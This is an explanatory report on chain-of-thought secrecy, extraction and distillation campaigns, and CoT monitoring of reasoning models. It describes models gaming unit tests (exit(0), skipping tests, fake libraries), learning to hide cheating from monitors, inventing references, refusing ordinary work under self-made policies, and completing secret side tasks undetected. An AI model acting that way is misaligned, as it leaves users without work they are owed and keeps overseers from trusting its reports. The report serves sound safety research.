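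Three months later, with Claude 4, Anthropic began using a smaller model to summarize long reasoning. It said that only about 5% of chains needed this and that most were short enough to display in full. Customers who wanted all the raw reasoning had to ask Anthropic for special access. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026, customers using Claude Opus 4.8 received a summary as standard, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning.

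Google made a similar change in May 2025. Developers using early versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Studio, Google's tool for trying out its models, could read the model's raw thoughts. Google replaced these with summaries under headings. Some developers objected because they had been using the raw thoughts to find out why their prompts failed.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and let users see its reasoning, but the company's founder, Elon Musk, said that xAI had obscured some of it to make the model harder to copy. The API for Grok 4, released that July, no longer returned readable reasoning.

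OpenAI gives developers who build on gpt-oss the model's raw reasoning so that they can study it and develop their own monitors. OpenAI said it had not directly supervised this reasoning, and it advised developers not to show it to end users unfiltered, because it could contain false or harmful statements, or information the model had been told to keep private. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss can therefore monitor reasoning that its customers never see, as OpenAI does with its own models.

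Most leading Chinese developers continued to publish their models' weights, which let anyone running the models read their reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues, for example, printed a passage of reasoning from Moonshot's Kimi K3 next to one they had extracted from Opus 4.8. This openness depends on how a company distributes each model, and a company can publish the weights of one model while keeping another behind an API.

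### Encrypted reasoning

A developer that hides a model's reasoning still has to let the model use it later. Suppose a customer's coding program sends a model a bug to fix. The model generates 3,000 tokens of reasoning and requests a test. The program runs the test and sends the result in a new request. To continue well, the model needs its earlier reasoning, which the customer has never seen.

The developer can store the reasoning and retrieve it when the next request arrives. But storing every conversation costs money, and some customers don't allow the developer to keep their data. The developer can instead encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer. The customer's program returns the encrypted block with its next request, and the developer decrypts it and gives the text to the model. OpenAI's current API documentation covers both methods. If a customer has turned off storage, the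 API returns encrypted reasoning by default.

Panfilov and colleagues describe these blocks as a form of authenticated encryption, which protects the reasoning against both reading and tampering:

(ciphertext, tag) = Encrypt(key, nonce, reasoning, header)

The header holds details such as the model's name. The nonce is a number used only once with a given key, so that encrypting the same reasoning twice gives different results. The ciphertext is the encrypted reasoning. The developer uses its secret key to compute the tag from the header and ciphertext, and if anyone alters either of them, the tag no longer matches. A customer therefore can't rewrite the model's earlier reasoning to steer what it does next.

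By July 2026 no provider had described its encryption in detail. Panfilov and colleagues recovered readable reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's encrypted blocks, and told the companies before publishing.

OpenAI's customers can't read a model's reasoning, but they pay for it at the same rate as visible output. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, with each response. If the reasoning uses up the customer's token limit, the customer can be charged for a response with no visible text. OpenAI suggests allowing at least 25,000 tokens when first trying out a model.

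The table compares the developers' choices, with the date to which each entry applies.

| Developer and model | What a customer can read | What happens to the raw reasoning | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | The answer, and a summary on request | OpenAI stores it or returns it encrypted | Late 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | The answer and a summary | Anthropic returns it encrypted | July 2026 |
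| Google, Gemini 3 series | The answer and usually a summary | Google returns it encrypted | July 2026 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | The answer | xAI withholds it or returns it encrypted | July 2025 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Everything the model writes | Anyone running the model can read it | Since August 2025 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Everything the model writes | Anyone running the model can read it | Since January 2025 |
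| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | The answer and the reasoning | Customers can read it | Mid-2026 |

### Learning from another model's reasoning

In distillation, the developer of the "student" model collects questions, has the "teacher" model answer them, and usually throws out the answers that are wrong. It then fine-tunes the student to predict what the teacher wrote, by lowering

−Σ log *p*(teacher's next token | question, teacher's earlier tokens)

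The sum runs over every token the teacher produced. If the student is trained only on the teacher's answer to a mathematics problem, such as "204", it can learn little except to associate that number with that question. If the training data also includes the reasoning, the student learns to predict each step, including those where the teacher identified a mistake and tried another approach. With reasoning as long as R1's, a single problem gives the student thousands of predictions to learn from.

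Reinforcement learning provides much less information per attempt than distillation. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, and under GRPO a model learns nothing from a question that it gets wrong every time. Distillation lets a weak model start from solutions it could not have found. In DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's outputs instead.

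A small set of reasoning examples can be enough to train a reasoning model when the base model is already strong. *RECAST* (2026) cites LIMO, which used 817 examples, and s1, which used 1,000, as evidence that carefully chosen examples can produce strong small reasoning models. The reasoning in the s1 examples came from an experimental Gemini model at a time when Google still displayed the model's reasoning.

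By 2026, developers were reporting large-scale attempts to collect their models' reasoning. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of a summary. The prompts included an instruction to keep the model's thinking in the language of the user's question. Google thought the range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

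Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had identified the three through internet addresses, account data and information from other companies. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind that response step by step. Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

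| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic does not say that MiniMax sought hidden reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Hiding the chain of thought does little to stop a company that wants examples of good code or tool use, since customers have to receive those outputs for the product to work.

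The dispute soon involved governments. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways to get around its access restrictions and harvest outputs. In September, three US agencies issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The advisory listed the models each company had targeted and how the company had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that US officials said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

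These accounts come from competitors and from a government in a trade dispute with China, and they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports conflicting views on distillation's role. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation itself is not illegal, and American developers use it on their own models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their outputs to train competing models.

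Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. According to the Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 weeks after its preview release and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhang (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, generated synthetic reasoning from a model's answers and summaries alone. Student models trained on this synthetic reasoning became considerably better at reasoning, and did better than those trained only on the answers and summaries. More informative summaries may therefore also make a model easier to copy.

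Neither result shows how much protection a developer gets from withholding the raw text. Measuring that would require comparing student models trained on a leading model's real reasoning with those trained on reconstructions of it, at the scale companies use for training. If the difference is small, the commercial case for secrecy is weak and the drawbacks for users and researchers are harder to justify.

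### Costs and benefits of showing the reasoning

Raw reasoning most obviously benefits people who build products. Suppose a company uses a model to check invoices, and the model rejects one dated 03/04. The raw reasoning may show that the model read the date as 4 March when the supplier meant 3 April. The company can then add a line about date formats to its prompt. It couldn't identify the misreading from a summary that mentioned only a problem with the invoice date.

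The benefit to ordinary users is less certain. Visible reasoning can help them spot an error, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, especially if the text doesn't reflect how the model produced the answer. Summaries have the same risk, since they usually read more smoothly than the original and users can't compare the two.

Outside researchers lose the most when a developer withholds the raw text. They can't measure how often the reasoning contains a plan to cheat, edit it to see whether the answer changes, or check a company's claims about its monitor. They can do all this with R1 and gpt-oss, and some of what they learn probably applies to other models. But each company trains its models differently, and researchers may learn little about a new, much more capable model by studying a year-old open one, so they often know least about the models that most need outside scrutiny.

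Encrypting reasoning also creates a privacy problem. People who use coding agents often post logs of their sessions online, and these can include blocks of encrypted reasoning that they can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 315,320 of these blocks from public repositories. In the blocks from genuine user sessions, they found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. In some cases, the user had removed private information from the visible log without knowing that the encrypted reasoning repeated it.

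Developers also have safety reasons to withhold some reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found harmful information in the hidden reasoning of models whose visible answers safely refused the request. This supports OpenAI's original concern about showing users reasoning that the company had not trained to follow its rules. The concern applies mainly to dangerous subjects, so it gives a company little reason to hide how its model solved an algebra problem or checked an invoice.

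OpenAI's most distinctive argument is that publishing a model's reasoning puts pressure on the developer to change it. Customers who see rude, confused or alarming reasoning will complain, and the company will want to train the model to write something nicer, which can teach it to hide its intent. DeepSeek's efforts to make R1's reasoning pleasant to read support this argument. But Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning without training it to sound like Claude, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure, at least for a while.

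A summary removes much of this pressure, because a company can improve the summary without changing the raw reasoning. This is probably the best argument for summaries from a monitoring standpoint, but it depends on the company leaving the raw reasoning alone, which customers can't verify. Hiding the raw reasoning also removes one reason to keep it readable, since customers won't notice if it becomes harder to read.

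### What a summary can lose

Summaries lose information mostly through compression. A summariser that reduces 20,000 tokens of reasoning to 400 has to leave out almost everything, and it will tend to keep the main approach and the result. If a model reasons mostly about repairing a program and mentions once that it will change the expected value in a failing test, the summary may describe only the repair and omit the sentence a monitor would flag.

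Some omissions are deliberate. OpenAI designed its o3-mini summaries to leave out unsafe content. This is sensible for text shown to the public, but it removes some of the evidence a customer could use to tell whether the model considered doing something harmful.

Summaries also hide changes in how the model writes. Anyone reading R1-Zero's raw text could see it mix English and Chinese, but a summary in the user's language would not have shown this. If a model's reasoning became terse, repetitive or hard to follow, a capable summariser might still turn it into clear paragraphs, and users would not see the change.

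A business customer can still run a CoT monitor on the summaries, and it may catch misconduct that appears in them. When it finds nothing, the customer can't tell whether the model did nothing wrong or the summariser left the misconduct out. Only a monitor with access to the raw reasoning can avoid that ambiguity, and for most commercial models only the developer can run one.

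## How a monitor reads reasoning, and the first tests on frontier models

OpenAI made its first CoT monitors by prompting GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. A program put the record of a run and a question about it into the prompt, and GPT-4o wrote a verdict. This needed no new training, so OpenAI could try it as soon as it had a reasoning model to monitor.

### The parts of a monitor

The full record of a run, called its trajectory, contains the user's request, the model's reasoning, its tool calls (such as opening a file or running a test), the results of those calls and the final answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compares monitors that see different parts of the trajectory. An action-only monitor sees the tool calls, their results and the answer, which was probably the usual arrangement before reasoning models. A CoT-only monitor sees just the reasoning, so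 researchers use it to measure how much the reasoning reveals by itself. OpenAI generally gives its working monitors the whole trajectory.

Extra information usually helps a monitor, but it can also mislead it. In a few of OpenAI's training runs, text in the model's final answer misled the monitor. The model had apparently written this text to get a higher score from the reward model, a separate program that graded its answers.

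What a monitor is told to look for matters as much as the text it reads. Suppose a model rewrites a failing test and tells the user. A monitor that looks for tampering with tests should flag the run, but one that looks for deception may let it pass. Loose wording in the instructions also causes false alarms. OpenAI once ran a monitor that looked for signs of self-awareness, such as references to the model's own training. It flagged a few hundred samples, most of them wrongly, partly because its first version counted phrases like "As chatgpt, I need to..." as signs of self-awareness.

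A monitor can output a yes or no, or a score, say from 0 to 100, for how likely it is that the model misbehaved. With a score, the developer chooses a threshold and flags every run above it. A lower threshold raises the monitor's recall, the share of bad runs it catches, but also its false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs it flags. One common method is to run the monitor on ordinary traffic, set the threshold at a false-positive rate the developer can accept, and then measure recall on test cases known to contain misbehaviour.

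The response to a flagged run depends on when the monitor reads it. If it reads the reasoning before the model acts, the developer can block the action, as Lanham imagined in 2022. If it reads the trajectory afterwards, a person can investigate. By March 2026, OpenAI was sending the more serious flags from its internal coding agents to a human reviewer within 30 minutes, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*. During training, engineers can repair a task the model has learned to exploit or lower the model's reward for the flagged run. Lowering the reward makes the monitor part of the training, which OpenAI's experiments in 2025 showed can go badly wrong.

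### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 runs and the model misbehaves in 100 of them, or 1%. The monitor catches 90 of these (90%) but also wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900 (2%). The developer receives 288 flags, about 31% of which are correct.

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flagged run, the 288 flags take 48 hours, including 33 hours on harmless runs. That is about a week's work, whereas reading all 10,000 runs would take nearly 1,700 hours, which is impractical. But a flag is weak grounds for acting without a person's judgement, because a developer who automatically stopped every flagged run would stop about two harmless runs for each bad one. The monitor also missed ten bad runs among the 9,712 it did not flag, and someone reading those at random would have to read about 970 to find each bad one.

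In general, if *b* is the share of runs that are bad, *R* is the recall and *F* is the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

This share is called precision. The monitor in the table always has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and only the model's rate of misbehavior changes.

| Bad runs in 10,000 | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
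|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 200 | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

As the model behaves better, the number of false alarms hardly changes while real cases become rare. In the last row, a reviewer reads about 22 harmless flagged runs for every bad one and may start to skim, even though the monitor is no worse than before.

Some real misbehaviour is common enough to fall in the middle of this range. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors in around 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success at about the same rate. The most serious behaviours are much rarer. As of March 2026, OpenAI had not found a real case of sabotage while monitoring its own coding agents.

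A developer can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms. If the stricter monitor caught 70 of the 100 bad runs and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones, 78% of its 90 flags would be right, but it would miss 30 bad runs instead of ten. Fewer false alarms may be worth the extra misses when the worst outcome is a badly repaired program, but may not be when it is sabotage. Guan and colleagues argue that recall matters most in safety-critical uses, provided false alarms stay manageable. In their experience, false alarms from deception monitors had not been a big bottleneck on OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

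### The deception monitor in o1's system cards

The earliest published use of a monitor on a frontier reasoning model came with the release of o1-preview. In the model's system card, a report on its safety testing, OpenAI (2024) described a "rudimentary" monitor that looked for deception. It defined deception as knowingly giving users incorrect information, or omitting something so important that they could come away with a false belief. GPT-4o served as the monitor, reading both the chain of thought and the final answer and giving a verdict with a reason.

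OpenAI first checked the monitor on a small internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive examples, where it was right 92% of the time. It then ran the monitor on 102,443 o1-preview responses to synthetic prompts that imitated ChatGPT conversations. The monitor flagged 811 of them, or 0.79%. OpenAI (2024) published the system card for the full o1 in December and reported that the monitor had flagged 180 responses out of the same total, or 0.17%.

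| Reason for the flag | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Made up information, apparently knowingly | 389 | 43 |
| Made up information unintentionally | 183 | Not listed |
| Gave a confident answer despite doubts in its reasoning | 18 | Not listed |
| Withheld help because of a policy it had made up | Not listed | 91 |
| Other, mostly harmless | 221 | 46 |
| Total | 811 | 180 |

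The monitor raised 811 flags on o1-preview, so its false-positive rate on this material was below 1%. Its 92% accuracy could suggest a higher rate, but wrongly flagging 8% of ordinary conversations would have produced about 8,200 flags. The results provide much less information about recall, because the count of flags leaves out any deception that the monitor missed.

o1-preview knowingly invented information mostly when users asked for references it could not look up. In one conversation about brownie recipes, a user asked for more references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not retrieve real web addresses and so should "format plausible ones". It then listed a dozen references with links, which OpenAI found didn't exist. Someone reading the reasoning could tell they were invented without trying the links.

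It is less clear that the model knew each link was false. In the forum discussion *Why is o1 so deceptive?*, a commenter pointed out that language models remember many web addresses from their training text. The first brownie link pointed to a real baking site with many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o seemed to treat the address as real when the commenter asked about it. On this view, o1-preview may have been recalling addresses as well as it could. The remark about plausible links still shows it had reason to warn the user, and it didn't.

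About half of o1-preview's flags involved information that its reasoning suggested was false or doubtful. The rest included honest mistakes and answers cut off by a length limit. For o1, half the flags came from policies that the model had made up. In one case, a user asked for help with a study plan for a Chinese university. The model concluded in its reasoning that this would be academic cheating, then refused without giving the user that reason. OpenAI did not consider this deception, but the monitor's question also covered leaving out important information.

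Flags for knowingly made-up information fell from 389 to 43 between the two cards. The full o1 may have made up less information, or it may have admitted doing so less often in its reasoning. The counts don't show which, because the monitor judged what the model knew from that reasoning.

OpenAI found no case of either model deceiving a user for any reason other than trying to satisfy the request. But the prompts imitated everyday conversations and gave the models little opportunity to pursue anything else.

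### Catching cheats in coding tasks

In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a more demanding test, on a reasoning model that was cheating during training. The model was in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. For each task, the model was given a partly written code repository (the files of a software project) and told to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that check whether parts of the code give the expected results. The model alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files.

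Two cheats spread to nearly all the training tasks. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the research, identifies them as `exit(0)` and `raise SkipTest`. The first ends a program before the tests can fail and returns the code that normally signals success. The second makes the testing software skip a test. OpenAI's chart of cheating during training shows a large spike for each, followed by a drop after the researchers noticed the cheat and repaired the tasks.

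Other cheats were more specific to the task. In one case, the tests checked only whether a function reported success, so the model wrote one that always returned "true". The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes another, in which the model built an imitation of pandas, a widely used data analysis library, that looked right but did nothing. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes further examples. In one, the model found compiled files accidentally left in a project and converted them back into readable code, which contained the solution. In another, it wrote a program to search for the test file while running and return whatever value the test expected.

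The monitor was GPT-4o, a much weaker reasoner than the model it was checking, but its job was also easier. A reviewer has to understand thousands of lines of code about as well as their author does to find a deliberate flaw in them, but needs only English to understand "Let's hack". In one transcript, the model explained that it would define a function to skip every test, wrote the function and added, "This should skip all tests."

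Baker's team gave one version of the monitor only the model's actions and another the full trajectory, including the reasoning. The version with the reasoning had far better recall. OpenAI's chart shows that it caught almost every cheat the action-only version caught, as well as many that the action-only version missed. The chart leaves out cheats that both versions missed, so it shows how much the reasoning helped but not what share of all cheating the monitor found.

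*The Most Forbidden Technique* asks why the action-only monitor did not do better, since both widespread cheats are visible in the code. One plausible reason is that programmers also use these commands legitimately, so the code alone may not show their purpose. Guan and colleagues later found a similar advantage across a wider set of tests, in which even a CoT-only monitor did much better than an action-only one.

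### Cheating that the reasoning leaves out

In the tests of 2024 and early 2025, both the models tested and the monitors came from OpenAI. Models from the same company may use similar phrasing that makes them easier for each other to read, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias in their own results. The coding experiment studied cheating that the model stated openly, so it did not measure how well monitoring works when a model cheats without saying so.

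*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) studies this second situation, which it calls implicit reward hacking. In one example, the identification number of a mathematics problem revealed the answer. The model used the number but never mentioned it, and its chain of thought looked harmless. The paper's detection method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at different points, much as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023, and records the reward the model would get at each cut. A model with a shortcut can earn the reward near the start of its reasoning, while a model that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning to earn it. On mathematics, TRACE detected cheating over 65% better than the strongest CoT monitor tested, and on coding, over 30% better than a smaller monitor.

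The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models often reveal their intent to cheat when cheating takes several steps and exploration, but frequently omit it when the cheat is more direct. This fits the argument from necessity, but OpenAI's model also tended to state plans as simple as `exit(0)`, probably out of propensity rather than necessity.

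A stronger monitor helps little when the evidence isn't in the reasoning it reads. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, with flawed rewards. In one task, the trained models wrote answers up to three times longer than the stated word limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. The monitor classified the reasoning as following the instructions and raised no flag, although a word count of the answer would have caught the problem. Switching to a much more capable monitor raised the two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Monitoring worked better when the gpt-oss models drafted the answer in their reasoning, where the monitor could check it.

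### Penalising "bad thoughts"

Since the monitor was good at finding cheating, Baker's team tried using it to prevent cheating. During training, they lowered the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. For this experiment, the monitor was given only the reasoning, so that the researchers could isolate the effect of supervising the chain of thought. They also used tasks with a simple weakness that was easy to detect automatically when the model exploited it, so they could count the cheating without relying on the monitor.

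At first, the model trained with the penalty solved more tasks properly than a baseline model trained without it, and it did not cheat more. With further training, it learned to cheat without triggering the monitor. It still cheated less than the baseline, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. This is obfuscation, in which a model keeps misbehaving but its written reasoning no longer shows its motive.

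A small example shows why the penalty can have both effects. Suppose a model earns 1 for passing the tests, and a flag from the monitor cancels that reward. In four attempts at a task, the model solves it honestly (earning 1), fails honestly (0), cheats openly (0), and cheats without mentioning it (1). Under GRPO, the honest solution and the silent cheat each get an advantage of +1, and the other two attempts get −1. Training therefore encourages honest work and concealment equally. On a task the model can't solve honestly, only the silent cheat earns a reward.

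OpenAI published a transcript from the penalised model. Most of the reasoning looks like a real search for a bug in how a program counts. Near the end, the model mentions fixing a function "or test adapted to behavior". It then replaces the check in the test with a command that does nothing, so the test passes whatever the program does. The baseline model, by contrast, had written that it would skip all the tests. A monitor that could see the penalised model's edit to the test would have had a good chance of catching it. OpenAI notes that this kind of cheating was possible only because the monitor saw no actions.

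Readers disagreed about whether the model was hiding anything. One LessWrong commenter first suspected that it was passing itself coded messages, because its reasoning was longer than the baseline model's and used the odd word "depurate". Someone else pointed out that the cheat was simple enough to carry out without any reasoning, so the text might be irrelevant to it. The first commenter then withdrew the suggestion of a full code but still thought the vague phrase about adapting the test was there to get past the monitor, and proposed checking whether the model depended on its written reasoning to cheat.

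The monitor misses this cheat either way, but the answer affects how far the result generalises. If the model just stopped mentioning a cheat that needed no reasoning, a penalty might be less able to hide schemes that take long planning. If it learned to plan in words the monitor would not recognise, a penalty could hide those schemes too.

Guan and colleagues later tried to produce obfuscation on purpose, in models about the size of o4-mini and on a broad mix of training tasks. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. That model became slightly harder to monitor on only one of 13 evaluations, possibly because the topics seldom came up during its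 training. Such a penalty probably reduces monitorability most when the model's reasoning would otherwise mention the penalised topics often.

OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It also warned that fixing only the tasks a monitor flags could favour cheats the monitor can't find, though it had no evidence that this had happened. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, thought the most important finding was that training against an unchanging monitor will probably produce a model that hides its cheating. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that developers should probably leave the chain of thought alone, but worried that people would treat this as a solution. He wrote that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of its reasoning even if no one had ever penalised deceptive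 reasoning.

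## Keeping training from shaping the reasoning

OpenAI's advice after its 2025 cheating experiments soon became a rule that developers should score what a model does but not its reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique* extends the rule to any technique for inspecting how a model produces its output. It argues that developers should train only on the output, because training on what the inspection finds teaches the model to defeat the inspection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a softer norm that, all else equal, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

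Let *q* be the task, *z* the model's reasoning and *o* everything the model does outside its reasoning, including its tool calls and its answer. Under the rule, the reward can depend on *q* and *o* but not on *z*:

reward = *r*(*q*, *o*)

When training rewards only a model's actions and final answer, two runs that match on both earn the same reward, whatever the model wrote in its chain of thought. The model has no direct incentive to hide or disclose anything there, so this rule can preserve the openness a model already has but can't make it more open.

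The rule prevents a developer from using the output of a monitor that reads reasoning in the reward, even though that monitor may be its best detector of cheating. DeepSeek did not follow the rule with R1, whose rewards for consistent language and safe content both depended on the reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has "strived to maintain" the rule since o1-preview, wording that is consistent with the lapses the company found in 2026.

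### The apparent contradiction in o1's announcement

It wasn't clear from the September 2024 launch post whether OpenAI was following the rule itself. OpenAI said both that it had taught o1 to reason about its safety rules and that it could not train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. It credited the safety training with raising the share of safe responses to harder harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview.

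OpenAI explained its method three months later, in a post titled *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The method begins with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI gives this model prompts together with the relevant safety rules, so that the model refers to the rules in its reasoning. A reward model that can consult the rules filters the responses. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, which teaches it to recall the rules without seeing them. The same reward model supplies part of the reward in the last stage, reinforcement learning.

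In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends an encoded request for a payment method the police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, recognises the trick and works through the policy on helping with wrongdoing before it refuses.

According to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, the reward model receives the reasoning when it selects examples for fine-tuning, but only the prompt and the final answer during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own summary doesn't specify this. If BlueDot is right, OpenAI trained the model to imitate examples of reasoning and then rewarded its answers, but never lowered its reward for bad reasoning.

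This is the best way to reconcile the two statements, but some tension remains. OpenAI says that the fine-tuning supervises the chain of thought. Teaching a model to imitate reasoning that consults a policy and then obeys it trains policy compliance onto the reasoning. The September 2024 statement is therefore accurate only for reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning against a monitor carry different risks. Fine-tuning makes the chosen examples more likely and may give the model a habit of thinking about harmful requests in an approved way. Reinforcement learning, unlike fine-tuning, has the model try many wordings and reinforces those that get past the monitor, which is how OpenAI's penalised model learned in 2025 to cheat without saying so in its reasoning.

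### The position paper of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues tried to get the whole industry to care about keeping reasoning readable. Their paper's 41 authors gave their own views rather than their employers'. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed it, though Bowman had found the evidence on this kind of oversight discouraging two years earlier.

The paper concluded from the arguments about necessity and propensity that reading a model's reasoning gives developers an imperfect but useful extra layer of safety. Besides exposing cheating, the reasoning can reveal that a model is only pretending to have desirable goals, even if it hasn't yet done anything wrong. It can also show that a test is unreliable, perhaps because the model has memorised the answers or has detected that it is being tested.

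Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor models' reasoning in several ways. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards doesn't depend on text that people wrote or rated, as earlier training did, so doing much more of it could make the reasoning less legible. Developers might also supervise the reasoning directly, to make it shorter, more rigorous or less offensive. New architectures might let models carry out long reasoning without writing it down.

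The paper also described indirect pressure, which can affect the reasoning even if no one grades it directly. A model uses many of the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answers, so training on the answers can change both. If human raters see the reasoning, it may influence which answers they prefer, and developers may then train a reward model on those preferences.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer that chose an architecture without readable reasoning could explain why in the system card.

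They did not ask for a ban on grading reasoning. They thought a developer might reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if this kind of supervision dramatically improved alignment. They also worried that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods. They made no recommendation about showing raw reasoning to users, because showing it might pressure developers to make it look safe.

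The paper left open how much grading a model could undergo before its reasoning became less useful to a monitor. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to consider this question for models they had already trained.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed the largest known accident in its *Alignment Risk Update*, which assessed Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Because of a technical error, the code that calculated rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The affected tasks involved office work, using a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, preference models, which are trained to score responses, also received the reasoning. The content of a chain of thought could thus raise or lower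 the reward. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task and measures how often the model completes it undetected. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. The rise is small, and the model's greater general ability could explain it without the accidental grading.

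Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes similar earlier mistakes by Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep the reasoning out of the grading. With Opus 4.6, a separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic found this error and reported it in the model's system card, but missed the much larger one that affected the same model.

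Redwood argues that the larger error should have been easy to find. Checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would have had about a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of revealing at least one exposed chain of thought, but only a 1% chance of finding an error that affected 0.01% of samples. Developers can also test for exposure automatically, at a much larger scale, by changing only the reasoning in a recorded run and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable screening process would have taken a couple of weeks.

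Anthropic may have had less reason to look, because it doesn't rely much on readable reasoning when it assesses risk. It said in its April report that monitoring a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect attempts at harm. It made the narrower claim that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the reasoning, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Redwood thinks that grading mostly affects how readily a model writes things down and does little to help it reason without writing. If so, the accident weakened Anthropic's narrower claim less than it weakened ordinary monitoring, which also relies on models volunteering information.

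### OpenAI's search of its own training runs

Redwood's post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. But after building a system to detect such grading automatically and running it on past training, OpenAI found that it had made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of its findings, and Redwood assessed them in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

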